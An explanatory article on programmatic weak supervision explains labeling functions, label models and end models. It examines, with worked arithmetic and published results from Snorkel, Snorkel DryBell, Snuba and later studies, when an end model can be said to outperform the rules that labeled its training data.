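# End models that outperform their labeling functions in programmatic weak supervision

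## Labeling functions, label models and end models

Programmatic weak supervision trains a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, without hand-labeled training examples. Instead, people write short programs that label the examples. These programs make mistakes, and most leave many examples unlabeled. A second procedure combines their outputs into one training label per example, and the classifier learns from the combined labels much as it would from labels given by a person. The classifier is often more accurate than the labels it learned from, and it can make good predictions on examples that no program labeled, which is a little surprising because the programs were nearly its only source of information about the right answers.

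Programmatic weak supervision is motivated by the expense of labeling data by hand. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Snorkel* that deep learning needs tens of thousands to millions of labeled examples to perform best, and only trained experts can label medical images or scientific papers. Category definitions also tend to change midway through a project. Experts then have to relabel everything, whereas a program only has to be edited and rerun.

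### Writing the rules

These programs are called labeling functions, or rules for short. A rule takes an example and either returns a label or abstains. Formally, it is a function $\lambda: X \to Y \cup \{\emptyset\}$, where $X$ is the set of possible examples, $Y$ is the set of labels and $\emptyset$ is an abstention. A rule may label some examples incorrectly, and its author doesn't have to know how often.

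The introductory tutorial of Snorkel, an open-source system for programmatic weak supervision, sorts YouTube comments into spam and "ham", its word for legitimate comments. Three of its rules are simple enough to state in a line:

- If the comment contains "check out", label it spam; otherwise abstain.
- If it contains "http", label it spam; otherwise abstain.
- If it has fewer than five words, label it ham; otherwise abstain.

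Running every rule on every comment gives a table of votes, called the label matrix, with one row per comment and one column per rule. Four of the comments below come from the tutorial; the second and last were invented to make the rules overlap. A dash marks an abstention. The right-hand column shows the clean label, the one a person would assign, which is not used to combine the votes.

| Comment | "check out" | "http" | Under five words | Clean label |
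|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please check out my vidios" | spam | – | – | spam |
| "check out my channel" | spam | – | ham | spam |
| "3:46 so cute!" | – | – | ham | ham |
| "Subscribe to me and I'll subscribe back!!!" | – | – | – | spam |
| "This looks so fun and it's a good song" | – | – | – | ham |
| "Check out my free games page", with an http link | spam | spam | – | spam |

Coverage is the share of examples that at least one rule labels. Here the rules cover four of the six comments. Label density is the mean number of votes per example, here 6/6 = 1.0. Two rules conflict when they give the same example different labels. On the second comment, one rule votes spam because of the phrase and another votes ham because the comment is short.

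An individual rule's coverage is the share of examples it labels. In the tutorial's training set, the three rules above cover 21.4%, 11.9% and 22.6% of the comments. Label density is the sum of these individual coverages, and it is about 1.6 for the tutorial's full set of ten rules. Ratner and colleagues report densities between 1.2 and 2.3 for five applications of Snorkel, most of them medical or chemical. Votes are therefore sparse, and a majority vote is often the vote of a single rule.

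Writing a rule usually means trading coverage against accuracy. The tutorial first tries the word "check", which covers 25.8% of the comments but also catches harmless ones such as "I'm only checking the views". The exact phrase "check out" is safer but misses "check me out" and "check it out". The tutorial settles on a pattern that allows other text between the two words, which covers 23.4%. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) also counts knowledge base lookups, models built for related tasks, off-the-shelf language tools and individual crowd workers as possible rules.

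Most projects still use some clean labels. Ratner and colleagues assume a small labeled development set, which people consult while building the system, and a separate labeled test set held back for the final evaluation. Both can be orders of magnitude smaller than the training set. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) describes using dozens to hundreds of development examples to choose between rules and tune training settings. The development labels do not supervise the classifier directly, but they do shape the rules, so they should be counted in the labeling effort the method requires.

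### Combining the votes

The simplest way to turn a row of votes into one label is majority vote. It leaves the second comment tied, and it gives a rule that is nearly always right the same weight as one that is barely better than chance. A label model instead estimates each rule's accuracy and weights the votes accordingly. The result is the weak label, usually a probability for each category.

Estimating accuracy without any correct answers sounds impossible. The information comes from how often the rules agree with one another, and Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a version short enough to follow by hand. Write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$, let $y$ be the unknown clean label, and let $a_i$ be the average of $\lambda_i y$. For a rule that always votes, $a_i$ is twice its accuracy minus one: 1 if the rule is always right, 0 if it is a coin toss. Since $y^2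 = 1$, the product of two votes $\lambda_i \lambda_j$ equals $(\lambda_i y)(\lambda_j y)$, and if the two rules err independently, the average of that product splits into

$$E[\lambda_i \lambda_j] = a_i a_j .$$

The left side requires no clean labels. It is the rate at which the two rules agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Three rules give three such equations for three unknowns, so that, for instance,

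$$a_1^2 = \frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\; E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]} .$$

Suppose rule 1 agrees with rule 2 on 66% of examples and with rule 3 also on 66%, while rules 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 58%. The averages are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, so $a_1^2 = 0.64$ and $a_1 = 0.8$, which means rule 1 has an accuracy of 0.9. The same arithmetic gives the other two rules an accuracy of 0.7. Rule 1 has the highest estimated accuracy because the other two agree with it more often than they agree with each other. The agreement rates would be the same if all three rules were wrong as often as they are now right, so Fu and colleagues assume that the rules are, on average, better than chance.

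An earlier approach, *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), estimates the accuracies by maximum likelihood. It gives each rule a probability of voting and a probability of being right when it votes. It then searches for the values that make the observed label matrix most probable, summing over both possible labels of each example because the true label is unknown.

Given the rules' accuracies, the label model combines their votes using Bayes' rule. Suppose the three rules with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 vote plus, minus and minus on a new example, and both labels are equally common. The probability of this pattern is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.081$ if the true label is plus and $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.049$ if it is minus. The probability of plus is therefore $0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049)$, or about 0.62, whereas majority vote gives minus.

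The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. Each rule's weight is its log-odds, $\log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is its accuracy. The first rule has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.85, so the weighted sum is $2.20 - 0.85 - 0.85 = 0.50$. A positive sum means plus, and log-odds of 0.50 correspond to the probability of 0.62. In this simple model, an abstention adds nothing to the sum. If every rule abstains, the probability stays at one half, so the label model provides no information about an uncovered example.

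If the rules beat chance, weighting their votes can change an example's label only when the votes conflict. Ratner and colleagues report that, in the five Snorkel applications, the learned weights improved label accuracy over majority vote by between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points. Two of the tasks had the same density of 1.2 but gains of 0.1 and 2.8 points, so density alone is a poor guide to the benefit. The weighting calculation also assumes that the rules err independently given the true label. Some label models make this assumption and others relax it, according to *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025).

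### Training the end model

The classifier that learns from the weak labels is the end model, or student. It can be anything from logistic regression to a deep neural network. One could round each weak label to the more probable category first, but rounding erases the difference between 0.62 and 0.99. The data programming paper of 2016 by Ratner and colleagues avoids this with a noise-aware loss. A loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label, and training consists of making it small. The noise-aware version takes the expected loss under the label model's probabilities:

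$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i E_{y \sim \tilde{y}_i}\left[\, \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y)\, \right]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the end model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ the $i$-th example, $\tilde{y}_i$ its weak label and $\ell$ the ordinary loss. For the worked example the term in the sum is

$$0.62\, \ell(h_\theta(x), +1) + 0.38\, \ell(h_\theta(x), -1) .$$

The usual logarithmic loss is smallest when the end model assigns plus a probability of 0.62. If the model starts at 0.5, this label pushes it toward plus about a quarter as strongly as a clean plus label would (0.12 against 0.5). Doubtful labels therefore still affect training, but less than clean ones do. The Snorkel tutorial, however, removes uncovered examples before training, on the grounds that they carry no signal and tend to hurt performance.

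The two models differ most in what they take as input. A label model of the kind described here uses only the row of votes, so any two examples with the same row receive the same weak label. In the table above, "Subscribe to me and I'll subscribe back!!!" and "This looks so fun and it's a good song" both have empty rows, although only the first is spam. The end model takes the comment's text as input instead of the votes, including words that no rule mentions. One training comment in the tutorial tells readers to check out some music videos and then begs them to subscribe. The "check out" rule labels it spam, and from enough comments like it a classifier can learn that "subscribe" also indicates spam. It would then classify the fourth comment in the table correctly, and the same kind of evidence could lead it to classify the second correctly despite the mistaken ham vote.

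Ratner and colleagues describe a task in which a classifier has to find statements that a chemical causes a disease. All 33 of their rules abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," but a neural network trained on the weak labels classified it correctly. This is a single example picked by the system's developers, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. In the tutorial, a logistic regression reached 94.4% accuracy on test comments, against 86.0% for the label model, but the label model's score includes random guesses wherever the votes were tied or missing.

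Some rules depend on slow tools or on data that will not be available when the classifier is in use, whereas the end model takes only the example as input.

### From distant supervision to rules written by language models

Programmatic weak supervision grew out of two older practices, distant supervision and crowdsourcing. In distant supervision, researchers match a knowledge base against text. If the knowledge base lists two people as married, a sentence that names them both becomes a training example of a marriage. Smith and colleagues describe this as a single heuristic whose labels people assumed were free of noise. In crowdsourcing, several annotators label the same items and disagree. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rate without an answer key.

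In 2016, data programming joined the two by letting any program a user writes take the annotator's place. Ratner and colleagues note that their model is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model when the rules are independent. However, crowdsourcing involves many workers who each label a few items, while data programming uses a handful of rules that each label a large part of the data. Their example, on sentences about genes and diseases, has three rules: a database lookup that labels few examples but is accurate, a text heuristic that labels many but is less accurate, and a hybrid of the two. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into the first complete system, with tools for writing rules, a label model and connections to standard training software.

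Language models have since taken over much of the rule writing, and sometimes they serve as the rules themselves. Smith and colleagues asked a language model a question about each comment, such as "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" A yes counts as a vote for spam, and any other answer counts as an abstention, because plenty of spam makes no request. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The ALCHEmist*, instead had a language model write the labeling programs and combined the programs' outputs with Snorkel. Labeling 7,569 documents this way took ten calls to GPT-4 instead of one per document, which cut the cost from about $1,200 to $0.70.

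Automated methods can also produce labeling functions that cover almost every example. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate keyword rules, then add rules based on the meaning of the text and small classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Across eleven text datasets, they report an average coverage of 98.9%, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier automated methods. When so few examples are uncovered, almost all of an end model's improvement over its weak labels has to come from covered examples whose combined label was wrong.

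## What counts as outperforming the labeling functions

"The end model outperforms the labeling functions" can refer to at least five comparisons, and a model can do better in some of them and worse in others. The comparisons differ in which score represents the labeling functions and which examples are included. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), whose *WRENCH* benchmark collects 22 weak supervision datasets, complain that some papers report scores for the combined labels and others for the end model. They also warn that two datasets with the same name can have completely different labeling functions.

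### Five comparisons

| Baseline | Examples that count | What beating it means |
|---|---|---|
| The best single rule | Those the rule labels | The end model is more accurate than the strongest rule where that rule votes |
| Majority vote | Covered examples | The end model is more accurate than an unweighted vote |
| The label model, where rules vote | Covered examples | The end model is more accurate than the combined labels |
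| The label model, everywhere | All examples, with some convention for abstentions | The end model is the better classifier for the whole dataset |
| A model trained on clean labels | All examples | The weak labels were worth more than that number of clean labels |

The three rules from the earlier worked example, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, show how the first three baselines can differ. Suppose all three vote on every example and err independently. Majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are right, which happens with probability

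$$0.441 + 0.378 + 0.049 = 0.868 .$$

The best single rule is right 90% of the time, so majority vote is less accurate than following that rule. The label model follows it even when the other two disagree, so its accuracy is also 90%. An end model that is right 88% of the time is therefore more accurate than majority vote but less accurate than the best rule and the label model. If it was trained on the majority votes, it is still more accurate than its training labels.

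A better label model doesn't guarantee a better end model. In *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) scored several label models on 14 datasets, then trained end models on the output of the strongest ones. In detecting spam comments on YouTube, a label model called Constrained Label Learning reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for majority vote. But the end model trained on the Constrained Label Learning labels reached only 81.8%, while the one trained on majority votes reached 90.9%. Majority vote has no consistent advantage as a source of training labels, though. The end model trained on it was 14 points more accurate than the votes themselves on TREC, a question classification task (63.9% vs. 49.9%), but about 7 points less accurate on SemEval, a relation classification task (76.8% vs. 84.2%).

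These differences are only approximate because Wu and colleagues scored the label models on all the data but the end models on only the test split. The YouTube test split has just 250 comments. A clean comparison would run the rules on the test examples and score both the label models and the end models on them.

Whether an end model beats a model trained on clean labels depends on how many clean labels the second model gets. The crossover point is the number at which that model matches the end model. A good result in this comparison doesn't imply a good result in the others. On a task of finding married couples in news articles, Ratner and colleagues trained an end model that tied with a model trained on hand labels but scored about three points below its own label model.

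### How to count an abstention

Suppose the labeling functions cover 40% of a dataset with two equally common classes, and 85% of the weak labels are correct. The label model then scores 85% if the evaluation leaves out uncovered examples, 34% if it counts every abstention as an error, and 64% if it labels uncovered examples by coin toss. An end model that gets 79% of all examples right is 45 points above the 34% score and 15 points above the 64% score. It is 6 points below the 85% score, but that score is measured only on the covered examples.

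All of these conventions are in use. The Snorkel tutorial guesses at random when rules tie or none applies, while Snorkel's library also includes a function that removes the examples no rule covers. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that an earlier error bound by Fu and colleagues counts every uncovered example as an error, even though a coin toss would get half of them right.

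Ties cause a similar problem. Ratner and colleagues measure the benefit of weighted voting as the number of examples it gets right and majority vote doesn't, minus the number where the reverse happens, divided by the total number of examples. They count a tied majority vote as not right, so breaking a tie correctly raises the label model's score, but breaking it wrongly doesn't lower it. Even arbitrary tie-breaking would look like an improvement under this definition, so some of the gains over majority vote in the previous section may come from ties.

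Coin tosses are also too easy a baseline when one class is rare. In the chemical reaction task of Ratner and colleagues, only 4.1% of the candidates are positive, so always answering "no" would be about 96% accurate. A sensible baseline there assigns the more common class to candidates that the labeling functions leave unlabeled.

### Label correction and coverage expansion

Two effects can make an end model better than its weak labels. Label correction means that the end model is more accurate on covered examples than the weak labels it trained on. Coverage expansion means that it predicts well on examples that no rule covered. Lang and colleagues, who call the first effect pseudolabel correction, write $S$ for the covered set and $T$ for the uncovered set. With $f$ for the end model, $\tilde{y}$ for the weak label and $y$ for the clean label, correction is the condition

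$$P(f(x) \neq y \mid x \in S) < P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid x \in S).$$

Expansion has no weak label to compare with, so Lang and colleagues judge "well" against random or arbitrary guessing. They also place an example in $T$ whenever the combined label is an abstention, which can include ties. Under the previous section's definition of coverage, however, a tied example is covered because at least one rule voted on it. Anyone measuring the two effects has to choose one of these treatments of ties and apply it to both models.

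Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two parts, weighted by their size. If $c$ is the coverage, and $A_S$ and $A_T$ are the accuracies on covered and uncovered examples, then

$$A = c\,A_S + (1-c)\,A_T .$$

If weak labels cover 40% of the examples and are 85% accurate, and a coin toss decides the rest, the baseline accuracy is $0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. The table compares this baseline with three possible end models.

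| Classifier | Covered (40%) | Uncovered (60%) | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then coin tosses | 85% | 50% | 64% |
| End model with expansion alone | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| End model with correction and expansion | 90% | 75% | 81% |
| End model worse than its labels, with expansion | 80% | 75% | 77% |

The end model that copies its labels on covered examples still beats the baseline by 15 points overall. An end model that corrects a third of the label errors gains only 2 more points, because its 5-point improvement applies only to the 40% of the data that is covered. The last end model is less accurate than its labels on covered examples but still beats the baseline by 13 points overall.

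The overall score therefore doesn't show whether the end model corrected any labels. An end model with 84% on covered examples and 79% on uncovered ones also reaches 81%, with no net correction. A study has to report the scores on covered and uncovered examples separately, along with the coverage. At the 98.9% coverage that Lam and colleagues report, even perfect predictions on the uncovered examples would add only about half a point over random guessing in a balanced two-class task.

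The magnesium sentence in the previous section, on which all 33 rules abstained, is a case of expansion. The network had no weak label to correct, so its right answer must have come from patterns it learned on other sentences. Ratner and colleagues' intuition is that as the amount of unlabeled data grows, the network is exposed to more features that occur alongside the ones the rules use. Perhaps enough of the sentences that some rule did label contained phrases like "after magnesium administration".

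Correction starts with a covered example that has a wrong label. Lang and colleagues use a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. It leaves all other reviews unlabeled. One reviewer who disliked a film wrote that watching it was "an incredible burden", and the rule labels that review positive. An end model that trains on this label and still predicts negative for the review has corrected the label.

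The same experiment gives a measured split. The rule covers only 6% of the reviews, and the end model is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Lang and colleagues report the following accuracies for the two classes:

| Reviews | Rule, covered | End model, covered | End model, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
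| Negative | 89.5% | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| Positive | 67.1% | 69.1% | 74.9% |

The end model clearly corrects the rule on negative reviews. On positive ones, its 2-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.6 points between training runs, and in the worst run it did worse than the rule. With the classes weighted by their approximate shares of the test set, the end model gains about 5 points over the rule on covered reviews and about 30 points over coin tosses on uncovered ones. Since 94% of the reviews are uncovered, correction adds only about 0.3 points to overall accuracy, while expansion adds roughly 28. The end model is far better than its rule but less accurate than a model trained on clean labels (81.8% against 89.4%).

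### Cases that are harder to judge

Some rules can't run on the inputs that the end model will receive. In a radiology project, Ratner and colleagues wrote 18 rules that label cases from doctors' written reports, then used those labels to train a classifier that uses only the X-ray images. The rules can't label a new image that has no report, so any useful prediction from the classifier beats them. That is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the classifier is more accurate than the labels it learned from. Testing whether it corrects errors in those labels would require past cases with both an image and a report. The published comparison is instead with a classifier trained on hand labels. The weakly supervised classifier had a 72.0% probability of ranking a random abnormal image above a random normal one, compared with 76.2% for the classifier trained on hand labels.

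Whether an end model counts as outperforming can also depend on the metric. Many papers on rare classes report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). In the task that contains the magnesium sentence, the end model of Ratner and colleagues had a higher F1 than the label model (45.3 against 38.5) and higher recall (54.3% against 30.4%), but lower precision (38.8% against 52.3%).

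By those figures, for every 100 true relations in the test set, the label model misses about 70 and raises about 28 false alarms, or about 97 errors in total. The end model misses about 46 and raises about 86 false alarms, or about 131 errors. It has a higher F1 score but makes about a third more errors. Always answering "no" would produce 100 errors, fewer than the end model, with an F1 of zero.

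Whether the end model is better here depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Someone searching the literature for unknown side effects may accept 58 more false alarms to find 24 more real ones, but someone who loads the output directly into a database probably wouldn't accept that tradeoff. An F1 score for the whole test set also mixes correction of the rules' labels with expansion to examples the rules skip. If the evaluation treats an abstention as "no", every true relation that the rules skip lowers the label model's recall, so the end model can raise F1 by finding some of those relations without correcting any labels.

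When the end model is pretrained, it is difficult to tell where an improvement came from. Suppose a language model classifies 90% of the covered examples correctly before training on weak labels that are 85% accurate, and 88% afterward. The trained model meets the definition of label correction, but the training made it worse. Comparing it with the same model before training, or with the same model trained on a handful of clean labels, would reveal this.

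Pretraining can matter this much. Lang and colleagues also trained a classifier that uses only word counts on the labels from their two-word rule. It matched the rule's accuracy exactly on covered reviews but classified every uncovered review as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 81.8% for the end model built on SentenceBERT. The same word-count classifier reached 84.9% when trained on clean labels. With such sparse rules, the better end model's performance on uncovered reviews probably depended mostly on its pretrained representation, and the weak labels mainly served to identify which direction in that representation meant "positive".

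Clean labels can also help an end model indirectly if researchers use them to decide when to stop training. Lang and colleagues used weak labels for this instead, and they note that the common practice of using clean labels gives a large performance gain.

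## Gains reported in research and industrial deployments

### Snorkel's four text tasks

In 2017, Ratner and colleagues compared end models with their label models on four tasks of finding relations in text. Chem involves finding chemical reactions in scientific abstracts, for a database that the US Food and Drug Administration wanted. EHR (electronic health records) involves finding pain levels at particular places on the body in clinicians' notes. CDR is the chemical and disease task that contains the magnesium sentence, and Spouses involves finding married couples in the news. The end model was always a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent neural network that was popular for text at the time.

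Each cell in the last two columns gives precision, recall and F1.

| Task | Rules | Development labels | Test examples | Label model | End model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem | 16 | 1,292 | 1,232 | 78.6 / 21.6 / 33.8 | 87.0 / 39.2 / 54.1 |
| EHR | 24 | 913 | 604 | 77.1 / 72.9 / 74.9 | 80.2 / 82.6 / 81.4 |
| CDR | 33 | 888 | 4,620 | 52.3 / 30.4 / 38.5 | 38.8 / 54.3 / 45.3 |
| Spouses | 11 | 2,796 | 2,697 | 53.5 / 62.1 / 57.4 | 48.4 / 61.6 / 54.2 |

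The end model has a higher F1 than the label model on three tasks, by 6.5 to 20.3 points, and a lower one on Spouses, by 3.2 points. Ratner and colleagues report that the end model improves mainly by increasing recall, by 43.15% on average. That figure is the mean of four relative changes: +81.5% on Chem, +13.3% on EHR, +78.6% on CDR and −0.8% on Spouses. Chem and CDR account for nearly all of it, partly because their label models had low recall to begin with. The average gain in recall is 12.7 percentage points.

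The largest gain, on Chem, also comes from very few examples. All six Chem scores are consistent with a test set of 51 true relations, of which the label model found 11 and the end model found 20, with three false positives each. If those counts are right, the end model raised F1 from 33.8 to 54.1 by finding nine more relations.

The weak labels probably don't explain the drop in precision on CDR, since the same network trained on hand labels did about as badly, with 39.9% precision and 58.1% recall. The test also put the label model at a disadvantage. Ratner and colleagues deleted half of the relations in the database that some rules use, then tested only on candidates missing from the remaining half. This shows whether the system can find relations that the database lacks, but the lookup rules could contribute almost nothing on those candidates.

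On Spouses, better training labels might not have helped the end model much, since the network trained on hand labels did no better. The label model also seems to have outscored the end model in a workshop where 14 researchers wrote their own rules for this task. The best participant's label model scored 50.0, while Ratner and colleagues report that the best full pipeline, which includes the end model, scored 48.7.

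EHR, the clinical case, is the most convincing of the four. Researchers at Stanford and the US Department of Veterans Affairs built the system on notes from 5,800 Stanford patients. For every 100 true mentions of pain in the test set, the label model misses about 27 and raises about 22 false alarms, while the end model misses about 17 and raises about 20. The end model is better on both kinds of error, which is not true of CDR or Spouses. It also beats an older set of hand-written text patterns (F1 of 72.2). But the test set has only 604 examples, and the patients all come from one hospital system, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on notes written elsewhere.

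None of these scores separates the gain from correcting wrong labels from the gain from labeling examples on which the label model abstained, because Ratner and colleagues count an abstention as a "no", on the grounds that true relations are rare. They used the development labels both to guide the people writing the rules and to choose the network's training settings. They report no confidence intervals for the scores.

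One might suspect that the end model owes its advantage to the label model's careful weighting. Ratner and colleagues tested this by training the same network on a plain average of the votes:

| Task | Label model | End model, unweighted votes | End model, label model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chem | 33.8 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| EHR | 74.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| CDR | 38.5 | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| Spouses | 57.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 |

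On the first three tasks, the network beats the label model even when it trains on unweighted votes, and this improvement accounts for about 70% of the total F1 gain. Weighting the votes adds another 0.5 to 5.5 points. Ratner and colleagues report that weighting adds 5.81% on average, again a relative figure, which corresponds to about 3 points. That average also includes a radiology task and a crowdsourcing task.

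### The TAC-KBP competition

In the 2016 data programming paper, Ratner and colleagues report a result on TAC-KBP, a competition in which systems extract relations between real-world entities from news articles. They started from a system that ran 40 rules in a fixed order and used the first label produced. They kept the rules, replaced the fixed order with a label model and retrained the end model. With hand-tuned features, F1 rose from 35.1 to 37.0, which they say would have won the 2014 competition. With an LSTM, it rose from 32.7 to 35.8, enough for second place.

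Both scores in each pair come from end models. Ratner and colleagues didn't score the rules on their own, so the result shows that one way of combining votes produces better training labels than another, but it can't show that the end model outperforms the rules.

The gain is still interesting because the rules rarely disagreed. At least one rule voted on 29% of the candidates, more than one voted on 1.4%, and the votes conflicted on only 0.15%. If the label model estimated that the rules were better than chance, it must have assigned nearly every covered candidate to the same category as the chain did. The labels differed mainly in confidence, and therefore in how much each one influenced training. The LSTM's precision rose from 37.7% to 47.5% while its recall fell by about one percentage point, as expected if the original labels had taught it some of the worse rules' false positives.

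Ratner and colleagues found gains of 0.5 to 4.9 points on two other tasks, involving genes and drugs. They or their collaborators had built the original systems, often over weeks of expert tuning. They scored everything on hand-labeled examples that the developers had not seen, but the main text doesn't include the number of clean labels used for tuning.

### Snuba and machine-written rules

People wrote all the rules in these tasks. Varma and Ré (2018), in *Snuba*, set out to automate this step. *Learning to Robustly Aggregate Labeling Functions for Semi-supervised Data Programming* (2021) describes the procedure, which starts from a set of labeled examples:

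1. Snuba generates many candidate rules. Each is a tiny classifier, such as a single yes-or-no test for a word or a logistic regression on a few features.
2. It keeps the candidates that are accurate on the labeled examples and that differ enough from one another.
3. It combines the votes of the chosen rules into a probability for each unlabeled example.

Snuba repeats the first two steps until it has used up the labeled examples or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

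Snorkel's users look at cleanly labeled examples for ideas when writing labeling functions, while Snuba fits its rules directly to such examples. Anyone who has those labels could also train an ordinary classifier on them, so an end model that beats Snuba's rules is useful only if it also beats that classifier.

Snuba can need many labels. In *Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data* (2020), it needed at least 200 randomly chosen sentences on a dataset about directions and 1,000 on one about musicians, which calls for many different rules, most with little support in a small sample. In a harder test, the researchers removed every sentence containing "composer" from the pool of starting examples and concluded that Snuba doesn't generalize to rules with so little evidence. They were comparing Snuba with their own system, which asks a person for feedback as it runs. They counted the positive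 examples each system found but didn't compare the accuracy of the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether an end model would improve on them.

More labels don't always help. In *AutoWS-Bench-101* (2022), Snuba performed poorly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and increasing the number of labeled images from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. Letting each of Snuba's rules use more features helped somewhat, but the benefit mostly stopped at four. The weakness was probably in the form of the rules, since a test on a few features may be too simple to tell digits apart.

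### Snorkel DryBell at Google

By 2019, Snorkel's users included Intel, Microsoft, Facebook and Alibaba, according to Ratner and colleagues. That is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show whether end models outperformed their labeling functions. Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), several of whom had also worked on Snorkel, provide measurements from Google in *Snorkel DryBell*.

The first of their three tasks was to detect content on a particular topic. One developer wrote ten rules, which labeled 684,000 examples. The second was to detect content about a category of products, with eight rules and 6.5 million examples. Both tasks used logistic regression as the end model. Google treats the actual scores as confidential, so Bach and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 relative to the same type of classifier trained directly on the development labels. They set that classifier's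 scores to 100.

| Model | Topic: precision / recall / F1 | Product: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label model | 84.4 / 101.7 / 93.9 | 103.8 / 102.0 / 102.7 |
| End model, all rules | 100.6 / 132.1 / 117.5 | 99.2 / 110.1 / 105.2 |
| End model, equal weights | 54.1 / 163.7 / 109.0 | 94.3 / 110.9 / 103.2 |
| End model, simple pattern rules only | 50.9 / 159.2 / 86.1 | 38.0 / 119.2 / 62.5 |

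The end model's F1 is about 25% higher than the label model's on topics but only 2.4% higher on products. Positives are rare in both tasks (0.86% and 1.48%), so the test sets of 11,000 and 13,000 examples contain only about 95 and 190 positives, and the gain on products could easily be due to chance. As in Snorkel's first three text tasks, the end model beats the label model even when trained on equally weighted votes, though on products the difference is tiny.

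The end model achieved this without some of the information that the rules used. Several rules rely on web crawls or on internal Google models that are too slow or expensive to run in production, while the logistic regression uses only features that are available there. To measure how much the unavailable resources contributed, Bach and colleagues removed every rule that depends on them and retrained. F1 fell from 117.5 to 86.1 on topics and from 105.2 to 62.5 on products. Including those rules therefore improved F1 by 36% and 68%, which average to the 52% gain that Bach and colleagues highlight.

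This comparison shows that a model can benefit in training from resources it can't use in production. But removing the rules that use those resources changes several things at once, because the rules that remain are fewer and match only simple patterns. Precision drops by half or more in both tasks, while recall rises. A plausible reason is that the end model had fewer negative examples to learn from, since some of the deleted rules in both tasks used a broad topic classifier to mark content as obviously irrelevant. A few good negative rules based on production features might have recovered much of the loss, but Bach and colleagues didn't test that.

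The development sets also contained many clean labels, 11,000 for topics and 14,000 for products. The developers used them to write the rules and tune the end model, and Bach and colleagues used them again to train the baseline. They estimate that matching the end model would take about 80,000 hand labels on topics and about 12,000 on products. Weak supervision therefore saved a lot of hand labeling on topics, but the development set for products already had more clean labels than the estimated 12,000.

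The product figure is also hard to reconcile with the baseline, because a classifier trained on the 14,000 development labels scores 100, yet 12,000 hand labels are supposedly enough to score 105. The two sets of labels probably came from different samples. If so, the crossover point depends on the sample.

The third task was to detect certain events on two Google platforms as they happen. The rules were 140 existing models and heuristics, all of which depend on information that isn't available in real time. A neural network trained on the label model's output found 58% more events than the same network trained on labels that were positive whenever at least one rule voted positive. An unspecified internal measure of quality rose by 4.5%. Like the TAC-KBP result, this compares two end models.

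### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Two recent experiments from a robotics laboratory at the University of Missouri compare the end model with its own labelers. In *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images*, Tousi, Farag and colleagues (2025) looked for the shallow channels that rainstorms cut into farmland. Their three labelers used large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The first was a Qwen model that answered a single question about eight aerial photographs of a location. The other two used the same Llama model, one with a single question and the other with fifteen questions about different visual signs of a gully. Snorkel combined the labelers' answers for more than 18,000 locations, and a much smaller vision model was trained on the combined answers.

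Tousi and colleagues then scored all of them on about 500 locations labeled by soil and plant scientists.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one question | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Llama, fifteen questions | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, one question | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Label model | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| End model | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

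The end model is 6 points more accurate than the label model and 5 points more accurate than the best labeler. The labelers apparently label every location, so uncovered examples don't inflate the difference, and the gain seems to come from correcting wrong labels. With 500 locations, though, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. Tousi and colleagues report no confidence intervals and describe no separate labeled set for tuning.

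The expert labels are uncertain too. A location counts as free of gullies only if every expert was absolutely certain about every photograph, so a single "not sure" counts it as having a gully. Tousi and colleagues chose this scheme from four because it agreed best with an older gully database and because missing a gully is the more serious mistake. They report the models' scores only under this scheme, so it's unclear whether the end model would still score highest under a less cautious one.

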